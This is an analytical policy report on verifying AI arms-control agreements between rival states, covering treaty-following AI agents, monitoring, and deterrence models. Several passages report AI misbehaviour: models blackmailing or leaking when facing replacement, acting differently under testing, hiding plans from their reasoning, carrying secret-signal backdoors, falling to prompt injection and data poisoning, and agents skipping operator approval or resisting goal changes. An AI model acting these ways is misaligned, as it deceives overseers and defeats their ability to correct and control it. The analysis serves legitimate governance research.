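**Distributed training.** State B could spread a large run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. With no loss of efficiency, 100 sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10²⁴ operations in 18 days. They would be slower over ordinary internet connections, though the difference is shrinking. MIRI's draft treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, so this arrangement would be illegal. But State A would have to find 100 small sites and establish that they were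 working together. Tracking the chips might be easier, because State B would still need 1,600 of them.

A developer can also improve a model's answers without further training by using more compute when the model runs, so that it can work on a problem for longer or try several solutions and choose the best. Daley warns that this can add real capabilities that a limit on training would not cover. A drone can do little of this because its processor is small and it must react quickly. But in a command post, State B could run an older open-weight model for hours on a single plan of attack.

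Monitoring that separates training from use would, by design, allow militaries to run models. A data centre with slow connections between its groups of chips could not train a frontier model, but it could run models that direct a military campaign. To prevent that, inspectors would have to know what the military was asking its models, and the military would have strong reasons to refuse to tell them. MIRI's *Summary* proposes chips that can run models but not train them, which would not prevent this use either. Some companies already sell chips specialised for running models, although MIRI thinks a determined state might still train on them.

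### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an AI treaty harder to agree on. He considers a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both can keep developing AI, but each gets warning of what the other is developing. Such a deal makes sense only if neither expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance, because otherwise the leader would lose by giving its rival time to react.

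Suppose States A and B made this deal, and State B reported only how much computing its chips did each month. State A could combine these totals with satellite pictures, job advertisements and chip purchases to estimate when State B's next model would be ready and how quickly State B could expand its computing in a war. Better AI would help State A detect a forbidden run, but it would also improve these estimates. State B would have to consider what State A might learn years later from the data State A had stored.

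State B would therefore try to report less, leaving State A less certain that State B was complying. Sceptics in State A's parliament and armed forces would demand more access before they accepted the treaty, and their demands would increase State B's fear of espionage. Daley argues that each step makes the next one worse, so better monitoring technology could leave the two sides further from agreement.

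Sceptics may make these demands honestly. In Daley's example from the nuclear test ban talks, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and said any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science could not determine how much risk a government should accept. Distributed training could lead to a similar dispute about AI, since it is a real way to cheat and nobody knows how well it would work in secret.

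Daley's argument is plausible, but he does not measure how strong the effect would be. It depends largely on how much State A would learn from the treaty that it doesn't already know. If satellites and job advertisements reveal most of State B's schedule anyway, State B protects little by refusing to report. The INF Treaty's neutron detector revealed little beyond what inspectors needed to know, which shows that a better instrument can also limit what inspections give away.

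Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, follows the same principle. The technology and the institutions that run it should reveal whether a state is complying without revealing anything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six limited verification tasks. Daley calls it conjecture that this could work for a whole monitoring regime against a hostile state. There is also no way for a treaty to control what intelligence services infer from other sources.

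He also wants governments to test doubts about cheating before people exploit them politically. Specialists would try to evade a proposed system under rules agreed in advance, and other teams would repeat the tests. A panel that both sides trusted would then publish how often the evasion worked, but not how to do it. New demands for access would have to be based on tested evidence.

Scientists from rival states could begin such work before any treaty exists. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI changes too fast for work at that pace, so Daley proposes short cycles of testing that participants revise as they go. He also says a monitoring system should check training runs in progress and allow quick challenges, with heavier consequences for more serious breaches. He expects these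 measures to slow the growth of mutual suspicion but not end it.

The spiral would probably be stronger for military computing. A commercial laboratory that reports its computing risks exposing trade secrets, whereas an army that reports the same figures for the data centre behind its targeting system may reveal when it is preparing an attack.

### The US-China dialogue on AI

The United States and China are home to most frontier AI development, so no monitoring regime would work without them. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a new dialogue on "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to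 statements from both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Neither statement includes any verification, and the two states have no limits on AI to verify. By mid-November, neither had announced declarations, inspections or monitoring of data centres. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two states to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This resembles the constraint between States A and B, but it commits neither government to anything an inspector could check.

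Plans for the incident channel were also still vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel would depend on governments choosing to report their own accidents. State B might use it to warn State A that a swarm had malfunctioned near the border, since silence could start a war, but would not use it to disclose a system it had built to break the agreement.

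Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notification at most, not comprehensive rules. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Declaring training runs to each other would require similar reporting rules and staff.

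## Treaty-following AI

Monitoring State B's data centres would not show State A what officers ask their models to do. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes building treaty compliance into the model. States would deploy AI agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal given in ordinary language with little further instruction, for example by searching files, writing software or assigning tasks to other programs.

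The proposal covers state-run AI agents for many tasks, from logistics to intelligence. For States A and B, it suits a large language model that assigns targets to drones from a command post. The small model inside a drone could not read a treaty, so constraining the drone itself would still depend on the approval step in the control program.

### Origin in law-following AI

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe introduced the idea behind treaty-following AI in a 2022 series of posts, *Law-Following AI*. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) developed it in a law review article of the same name. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. Human officials may refuse illegal orders, but a government staffed by henchmen would meet less resistance. Lawsuits would do little to restrain such a government, because legal immunity often protects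 officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to use only agents designed to refuse illegal orders.

Earlier scholars tended to assume that programmers would need to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that leading models can already read laws as written and reason about them with some reliability. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want governments to verify that agents obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any government power. The idea is still mainly a research programme. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes how more than forty scholars met for three days to work on it.

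Maas and Olasunkanmi extend the idea to treaties because AI henchmen would cause trouble even for an honest state. Suppose State B means to keep its agreement, but an agent planning an attack skips the operator's approval because it calculates that doing so would help State B win. State A would see only the attack and would probably assume that State B had ordered it. People in the agent's position might object, leak the plan or fear prosecution, but an agent has none of these reasons to hold back. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

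The two proposals differ on the agent's legal status. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an analogue for this status in Spanish law. In Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal, only states have duties under the treaty, and its text serves as a design specification for their agents.

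### How an agent would apply the agreement

Suppose an officer tells State B's agent to send 40 drones into a valley and attack every armed person there for the next hour. Before acting, the agent would write out its reasoning, as many current models do when they work through a hard problem. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest roughly these steps:

1. The agent identifies a possible breach, here that no operator will approve the individual targets.
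2. It finds the relevant provision and considers what "approval" could plausibly mean.
3. If the text leaves the matter unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the order is to be a breach and compares this with a level of legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
5. It either proceeds or refuses, and may suggest an alternative, such as sending each target to an operator first.

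Doing this for every order would take too much computing power. An agent could instead rely on rules of thumb for routine orders, reuse stored reasoning from similar cases, or consult another agent that specialises in legal questions.

The usual rules for interpreting treaties come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers how the parties have since applied the treaty. States A and B could help the agent by writing down why they require approval. If the stated purpose were to have a human judge each attack on a person, the agent would have good grounds to reject the officer's order. The Convention also lets parties give a word a special meaning, so they could define "approval" themselves. Because agents can search very long documents, the parties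 could write separate rules for individual bases. A tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases before any real dispute arose.

A harder problem is that government lawyers often look for a defensible reading that favours their own state, even if a neutral judge would prefer another. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that a state would deploy an agent that entirely ignored the state's interests. State A's agent might then require approval for each target while State B's agent accepted approval for a whole group, and each state could call its agent treaty-following. They suggest that parties might tolerate minor differences in interpretation, but in this example the treaty's whole constraint could depend on whether each target needs separate approval.

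### Holding the state responsible for its agent

If the agent broke the agreement, State B might say that the software had acted by itself. In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out articles on when conduct counts as a state's own. Courts and governments widely accept these articles as a statement of existing law, and Maas and Olasunkanmi find several grounds in them that could make a state responsible for what its AI agents do.

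| Ground | How it could apply to State B's agent |
|---|---|
| The agent is an organ of the state (Article 4) | State B's law makes it one, or it depends completely on State B |
| The agent exercises governmental authority (Article 5) | State B's law gives it that authority |
| The agent acts on the state's instructions or under its control (Article 8) | Officers give it orders and can shut it down |
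| The state adopts the conduct as its own (Article 11) | State B endorses the attack afterwards, or perhaps accepts responsibility in the treaty beforehand |

Intention does not matter under these rules, and a state remains responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. One obstacle to attributing an AI agent's actions to a state is the Commission's comment that an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that people configure, deploy and instruct the agent, which may be enough to meet this requirement. The Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed in 2022 that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving such weapons.

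They advise against making agents legal persons under international law, because that would let State B deny responsibility for what its agent did. They prefer a clause stating that each party answers for its own agents. Without such a clause, a sophisticated agent could also conclude that the treaty binds only states and therefore doesn't apply to it.

These rules settle who is responsible once the facts are known. State A would still have to prove what happened, and Maas and Olasunkanmi compare the difficulty to that of tracing a cyberattack. State A might learn from a captured drone that State B owned it, but not what the agent in the command post had told it to do.

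### Whether inspections would be less intrusive

With ordinary models, State A would have to watch State B's orders to confirm that State B never orders a forbidden attack. If State B's agents reliably refused such orders, State A would need to know only that the agents had this limit and kept it. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that this would ease the transparency-security tradeoff, because inspectors would not have to follow how State B uses its agents.

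Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest several ways to check that AI agents follow a treaty. Inspectors could confirm that the weights running in a data centre match an approved version. They could also measure energy use to detect extensive computing that an agent's written reasoning left out. The parties could require every agent to connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare samples of its legal judgments with those of an independent agent. As a precedent, Maas and Olasunkanmi cite secure facilities where technology companies have let foreign governments inspect their source code.

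Some of these checks could expose State B's military planning. Samples of an agent's legal judgments could reveal which attacks State B's officers were considering, and a record of energy use could reveal when they were planning one. Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that their framework removes one verification problem and creates others. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar rule, that AI systems should not help violate international agreements, and expect that checking it would require substantial access. Inspectors would probably have to repeat parts of the training and examine the records of it for hidden exceptions, then confirm that State B was using the model it produced.

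State B would therefore reveal less about its orders but more about how it builds AI. It might accept this if the model were general-purpose, since its training methods may be less sensitive than its war plans. It would be less willing if it had trained the model on its own military doctrine and intelligence.

### How reliably models keep such limits

Recent tests suggest that models are better at interpreting law than at following rules. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup moot court, a leading student competition in international law. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. Maas and Olasunkanmi report this result but consider today's agents too brittle and unreliable for anyone to put the treaty-following framework into practice directly.

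In tests, leading models acting as agents inside an organisation resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change of goal, often despite direct instructions not to. Other research has found that models may adjust their behaviour when they recognise that someone is testing them. None of these tests involved a weapon, but they bear on State A's problem, because an agent that refused every forbidden order during an inspection might not refuse one in a war.

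An agent's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that a model can reflect on a legal problem and decide to refuse. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models how to identify customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as a matter of obligation. The models described the correct method, but follow-up questions about how they had reached their answers revealed that they had run a general literature search that included reports by non-profit groups. In another experiment, developers penalised a model for openly planning to misbehave, and it learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning.

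Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states might accept an agent without understanding its reasoning. The parties could test it until they agreed that its conclusions were acceptable, much as people assess a human judge by the consistency of the judge's rulings. This seems reasonable for random mistakes, but it would not protect State A if State B had trained the agent to ignore the limit when it received a secret signal.

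The limit is least durable against the state that owns the model. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the usual training that makes it refuse requests. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but Scher and Thiergart say the problem is unsolved. They add that most of this research assumes an attacker with less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, whereas a state might spend more than the original training cost if it could do so secretly. They estimate that a dependable version might be ready in "1–100? years".

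A limit trained into an AI system could still help a state that wants to keep to it. It might prevent a forbidden attack that an impatient officer orders or that the system chooses unprompted. It would do much less to stop a government that had decided to break the agreement.

### The military objection to a weapon that can refuse

A commander could object that an agent able to refuse forbidden orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that officers give an agent 1,000 orders a day, five of which would breach the agreement. If the agent catches 90% of the forbidden orders and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones, about ten of its roughly 14 daily refusals will be of lawful orders. Officers would soon distrust its refusals. Scher and Thiergart also expect that states may reject such a rule because they fear a model that does not put national interests first.

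An enemy could also try to make an agent refuse orders by hiding instructions in documents or messages that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. State A might plant a false report that a ceasefire had begun, or that the armed people in the valley were police. It could also distort the sources the agent uses to interpret the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that has published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence what language models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time.

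Part of the reply is that armed forces already rely on soldiers, who have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders and who sometimes misjudge an order or believe a false report. Removing the limit also would not make the agent harder to deceive. An agent that accepts a false report of a ceasefire might also accept a false report that State B's own troops are the enemy, and without the limit it could attack them.

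The parties could also keep the limit narrow, for example by requiring only that an operator approve each target. The agent can check for that approval in State B's own records, whereas deciding whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm takes far more judgement and depends on more information that an enemy could falsify. When an order is doubtful, the agent could ask a senior officer to decide instead of refusing outright. But State B's government could tell the officer to approve everything, so the parties would need a sealed record of each decision, like the one Gubrud and Altmann propose for attacks.

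None of this removes the disadvantage that matters most to State B. Even a perfectly accurate agent would have to refrain from attacking people when jamming cuts its link to the operators.

### State B keeps its compliant agents and builds another system

Suppose State B uses treaty-following agents every day and lets State A's inspectors confirm that the agents refuse forbidden orders. In a separate building, State B's engineers copy one of the agents and fine-tune the copy to obey those orders. The inspectors' findings remain true of the declared agents but don't cover the copy.

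State B could run the copy on very little hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that some of the best models needed only about ten chips to run. That is fewer than the 16 H100s a state could leave unregistered under MIRI's draft treaty.

Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise part of this problem. They ask whether a treaty should cover only agents in certain roles, all of a state's agents, or every agent on its territory, since a treaty limited to certain roles would let a government pass forbidden work to another department. They also ask how states could deter a party from running unconstrained agents in a hidden data centre, or through a private company whose actions it could deny. They answer that a data centre is hard to hide, even if the state rents one abroad or converts a Bitcoin mine.

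That answer may hold for large-scale evasion, but State B needs only a small server. Maas and Olasunkanmi do not estimate how likely State A would be to find such a system or how long that would take. They also leave open whether other states could verify that all deployed agents still follow the treaty and that nobody can easily evade it.

Patell and Guest identify the same gap when they consider how the United States could assure its rivals that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The rivals would have to believe that the American systems they know about would refuse to help, and that no other highly capable systems exist. Confirming that there are no hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing across the country. Even that would not be enough for State B's drones, because the easier ways around the constraint need hardly any computing.

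### Whether compliant agents could refuse to build a replacement

Developers already use AI systems to help build new ones, so a treaty-following agent might refuse to help State B build an unconstrained successor. Patell and Guest describe an arrangement in which each system would assist with AI development only if the next one kept the same guarantee. That system would then apply the same condition to its own successor. Scher and Thiergart suggest that agents could also refuse to do research that would help a state get around limits on training.

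Such a refusal would hinder State B most if it were trying to build a new frontier model and relied on AI for much of the work. It would then have to use weaker assistants or more people, which would take longer and give State A more time to notice. Monitoring large training runs is also best suited to catching this kind of project. For cheaper projects, State B could use an older open-weight model as its programming assistant or do without AI.

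State B could also divide the work so that no single task looked forbidden. One agent might improve a model that finds people for mountain rescuers, while another adapted it to a military camera and a third shortened the drone's response time. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent in a group may conclude that its own part is lawful even when the combined result is not. An agent could avoid contributing to such a result only by refusing much legitimate work. Patell and Guest similarly warn that limits broad enough to cover every dangerous invention might also block beneficial research.

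Making the guarantee last would create new dangers. Developers need to be able to change a system's goals when they find a fault, and an agent that protected its limit from change would interfere with that. Patell and Guest add that whoever controlled the technique could use it to lock in harmful principles as easily as good ones. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, agents might need extensive network access and authority to ensure that their successors followed the treaty. Most governments would probably refuse to grant such powers, and granting them would be dangerous if the agents were faulty.

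Even if an AI agent successfully refused a forbidden request, the refusal would not alert State A. State B could turn to a few trusted engineers and an unconstrained model, and State A would find out only if one of the engineers talked. An agent that also reported forbidden requests to State A would provide much earlier warning, but State B would be very unlikely to install a system in its own command post that reports to another state.

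## Penalties triggered by detected development

Suppose one of State B's engineers does talk, and State A learns of the unconstrained system before it is ready. State B would have considered that risk before starting the project. Whether the risk deters State B depends on how likely discovery is, how much the project costs, and how other states would respond.

### When a penalty deters

Let *G* be the value of the unconstrained system to State B, compared with keeping the agreement, if State A does not discover it in time. Let *c* be the cost of developing the system, *L* the penalty, and *p* the probability of timely detection. State B pays *c* either way. If State A misses the project, State B ends up with *G* − *c*. If State A detects it in time, State B loses the gain and pays the penalty, so it ends up with −*L* − *c*. Its average result from cheating is

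(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* − *c*

An honest State B gets zero on this scale, so cheating fails to pay when

*p* > (*G* − *c*) / (*G* + *L*)

The numbers in the table are invented and have no particular unit, since only their proportions matter.

| Project and penalty | *G* | *c* | *L* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap project, modest penalty | 100 | 5 | 50 | 63% |
| Expensive project, modest penalty | 100 | 60 | 50 | 27% |
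| Cheap project, severe penalty | 100 | 5 | 300 | 24% |
| Cheap project, severe penalty imposed one time in five | 100 | 5 | 60 on average | 59% |

Raising the development cost from 5 to 60 helps deterrence about as much as making the penalty six times larger. Deleting a drone's approval step costs State B almost nothing, so State A would need a high chance of detecting work that leaves hardly any trace. A secret frontier model is expensive, so State A could deter that project with a much lower chance of detection, and the project is also easier to detect.

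The last row shows how much an unreliable threat weakens deterrence, and even 59% is optimistic because it assumes that State A always stops State B from benefiting, even when nobody imposes the penalty. Governments that hesitate to punish may also do nothing about the weapon. If State B kept its gain and escaped the penalty four times in five, the required probability of detection would be 95 / (0.2 × 400), or 119%, so even certain detection would not deter it. The response to Russia's 9M729 missile came close to this, because the United States discovered the missile years before its deployment and Russia kept it.

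Penalties have to be larger for violations that State A discovers only after State B has gained from them. For example, sealed recordings might prove after a war that State B's drones attacked without approval. Only the penalty can deter such a violation, so *p* must exceed (*G* − *c*) / *L*. That threshold is 32% for a penalty of 300, but a penalty of 50 would be too small at any *p*.

### How long State A has to look

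Suppose State A has a 10% chance of discovering a secret project by State B in any given month. Its chance is 27% over three months (1 − 0.9³) and 92% over 24 months. The project would have to last nearly ten months for State A to reach the 63% in the first row. If State B needs only one night to edit its software, State A's chance of discovering the work while it is under way is about 0.35%.

State A must discover a project early enough to leave time for its response. In the earlier example, it had to discover an eight-month project within the first three months. Its chance of doing so was 27%, compared with 57% over the whole eight months.

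This calculation treats each month as a fresh chance of detection, which favours State A. If State B has found a good hiding place, a second year of searching may add little, as the long concealment of the Soviet biological programme suggests. An edit made in one night can also be discovered for as long as it stays on the drones, but State B can avoid that by waiting until the eve of war to install it.

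### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats State B as a single decision-maker that knows its chances and cares only about the average result. Real governments may be reckless or badly informed. Deterrence depends on State B's belief about *p*, so a secret intelligence source that would certainly expose the project cannot deter State B if State B does not know about it. State A could reveal the source, but State B might then find a way to evade it.

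The value of cheating also changes with the political situation. If State B came to expect a heavily jammed war, the gain might rise from 100 to 300. With a development cost of 5 and a penalty of 50, the required probability would rise from 63% to 84%. If the penalty consisted of trade sanctions and the war would end trade anyway, *L* would fall to zero just as the gain from cheating rose, and the required probability would reach 98%.

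### Inspection games

Game theorists began studying problems of this kind in the 1960s, when governments were negotiating a nuclear test ban. In a 1962 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Melvin Dresher analysed a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than the other side has opportunities to cheat, so each side has to guess when the other will act.

In the simplest inspection game, State A chooses whether to inspect and State B chooses whether to cheat. If State A always inspected, State B would comply, but State A would then skip inspections to save their cost, and State B could cheat. Both therefore act unpredictably. State A inspects just often enough that State B gains nothing on average by cheating. If every inspection exposes any violation in time, the inspection rate is the same (*G* − *c*) / (*G* + *L*).

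State B's rate of cheating depends on State A's costs, which the formula leaves out. If an inspection costs State A 2 units and catching a violation saves it 40, State B will cheat 5% of the time. At any lower rate, State A would stop inspecting. The political scientist George Tsebelis concluded from this in 1989 that a harsher penalty makes the inspector inspect less and leaves the rate of cheating unchanged.

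An inspector can avoid this result by committing to a rate of inspection in advance, as Michael Maschler showed in 1966. State B then complies because it knows that State A will not cut back on inspections. A treaty with a fixed inspection schedule provides some of this commitment, as long as parliaments keep funding inspections when no violations are found.

Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, described earlier, resembles these games, but the states interact repeatedly and the penalty is the loss of the deal's future benefits instead of a fixed sum. This penalty suits an agreement between two rivals with no court to enforce it, but State A can't punish State B by more than the deal was worth to State B.

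### False alarms

So far, State A has been certain of what it detected. Suppose instead that a monitoring system makes 1,000 assessments a year of whether a state is complying, and that the state is cheating in 5% of them. The system raises an alarm in 80% of the cases where the state is cheating and 5% of the cases where it is complying. It would then detect 40 of the 50 cases of cheating and raise about 48 false alarms in the other 950 cases, so only 46% of its alarms would be correct.

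This problem would get worse if the agreement succeeded. If only 1% of states cheated, just 14% of the same system's alarms would be correct. A 5% false alarm rate may also be too optimistic for drones, because armies at war update their software so often.

Automatically punishing every alarm would also penalize honest states for false alarms. With a severe penalty of 300 units, a compliant state would lose an average of 15 units a year, which might be reason enough not to sign. Because compliance would protect a state less from punishment, the detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise from 24% to about 28%.

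A government that waits for a second check before punishing can be much surer that a state is cheating, but it will punish less often and later. If inspectors followed up every alarm with an equally accurate test that made independent mistakes, 93% of the states that failed both checks would be cheating. But together the checks would catch only 64% of the cheats, barely more than the 63% needed in the first row of the earlier table.

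### Four proposals for AI

Published proposals differ most in how much certainty they require before anyone acts, and in who decides. Daley proposes mild consequences that the parties agree on in advance, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI escalates to military force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage dangerous projects without waiting for a treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends this idea against its critics. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks expects small groups of states to act together (*National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, 2023).

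| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated consequences | Large training run that a state did not declare or allow others to monitor | The parties, under rules they agreed in advance | Closer inspection; loss of access to the other side's markets |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Breach of limits on training, chips or research | A US-China council; any party by itself if the evidence is credible | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
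| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | A project that a rival considers a threat to its survival | Each rival for itself | Sabotage, from cyberattacks to air strikes |
| Small-group action | Misuse of national security AI, as the group sees it | Like-minded states | Espionage, covert action, sanctions, prosecution |

Only Deeks writes specifically about AI for national security. The other three proposals are about the most advanced general-purpose systems.

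### Graduated consequences

Under Daley's example agreement, AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the United States and China would compare these records with chip inventories and request access to a site if they did not match. The two governments would have agreed in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences, such as enhanced inspection or suspending each other's access to markets.

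When the evidence of a violation is weak, the first response should be mild. If fewer than half of all alarms are true, a state can reasonably ask for another inspection but not for sanctions. The extra inspection also serves as a second check to distinguish honest states from cheats. If states agree on the responses in advance, they save time and make it harder for a government to invent a new standard after an accusation.

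An honest State B would still dislike the first step, because inspectors might learn military secrets during the extra visits. State A could even raise doubtful alarms to get those secrets. Daley's requirement that monitoring reveal only whether a state is complying would reduce this temptation, if engineers can meet it. Closing markets hurts companies in the state that closes them as well as those in the state being punished. A government under pressure from its exporters may therefore hesitate, which would make the penalty unreliable, as in the table.

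Daley does not claim to settle who would judge ambiguous evidence, or which states would stay united once cheating looked tempting. He expects politicians to argue over how large a run the system must detect, with what probability and how quickly. The formula cannot resolve these arguments about *p*, because each side will also have its own estimate of *G*.

Modest penalties could deter a secret frontier training run, since the project's high cost already does much to discourage it. They are poorly suited to deterring State B from altering its drones' software, because an army that expects that software to decide a war would not give it up to keep its access to State A's market.

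### Escalation up to military force

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines for responding to accusations of cheating. A state that suspects another of cheating notifies that state and the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, allows up to ten days for an answer. If the answer does not satisfy the accuser, the Council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours.

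Inspectors could therefore be inside about a week after the first complaint if the Council acted at once, compared with the months available under the Iran deal's sanctions clause. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Council, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a Council of 15 states that approves inspections by majority. This removes the veto, though the great powers would be less likely to join a body that could outvote them. In both versions, the accused state also has a say in which inspectors come.

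If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures, and military strikes on data centres.

Any party may also take Protective Actions without the Council's recommendation if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The target may be a state that never joined. Except in an emergency, the attacker must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise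 a state that acted unnecessarily.

Letting one state decide makes the threat credible because a Chinese or American veto cannot prevent a response. It also makes the consequences of false alarms far worse. If "credible evidence" meant an alarm like those in the example above, more than half of the strikes would hit states that had complied with the treaty. The Council could find such a strike unjustified, but only afterward. A nuclear power that knew it was innocent might not feel bound by its promise not to treat the attack as a provocation.

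The legal basis is also open to dispute. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers reject its use against a threat that has not yet materialised. Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way and that writing the practice down makes the rules clearer. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These examples show that states will use force against weapons programmes, but they are weaker evidence that force helps other states verify what remains. After the 2025 strikes, inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

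A state could try to escape the penalties by withdrawing from the treaty, as North Korea did from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. Their draft treaty requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters of chips and its chip-making equipment. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. A state that has decided to leave may not cooperate with any of this, so the clause depends on the same threat of force.

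Scher and colleagues mention stronger options they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular licences from several countries, which would stop issuing them to a state that broke the agreement. Such penalties would be quick and kill no one. But each government would give its rival a way to cripple part of its economy during a crisis that had nothing to do with AI.

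They also considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them. A state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to notice and respond. They rejected this option to preserve useful AI, so their treaty has to rely more on detection and penalties.

State B's drones would rarely trigger these measures, since the treaty is aimed at superintelligence, but a secret model for directing a military campaign might. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds a presumption that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. If State B secretly trained a large planning model, State A could therefore treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever State B said about its purpose.

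### Preventive sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons fast enough to dominate every rival, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces. Rivals would disable the project before that happened, and a state that expected this would have less reason to start it.

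The trigger they describe most clearly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. Responses would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists poisoning a rival's models and, at the extreme, destroying its data centres or its supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these responses are pre-emptive, not retaliatory, so it does not matter whether the victim can identify the attacker.

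Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues object that a state that stops its project loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the formula, sabotage alone takes away the gain but imposes no further loss, so *L* is zero. With a gain of 100, State B would carry on with a project costing 60 unless the chance of timely sabotage exceeded 40%. For a project costing 5, the threshold is 95%. Sabotage could therefore discourage expensive AI projects, but it is close to useless against cheap ones. If a project offered world domination, the gain would be far greater than 100, and even a very expensive project might be worth the risk.

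Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. Threats tied to the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These are reasons to expect delay, but the case for full deterrence depends on their further claim that no state would continue despite such a response.

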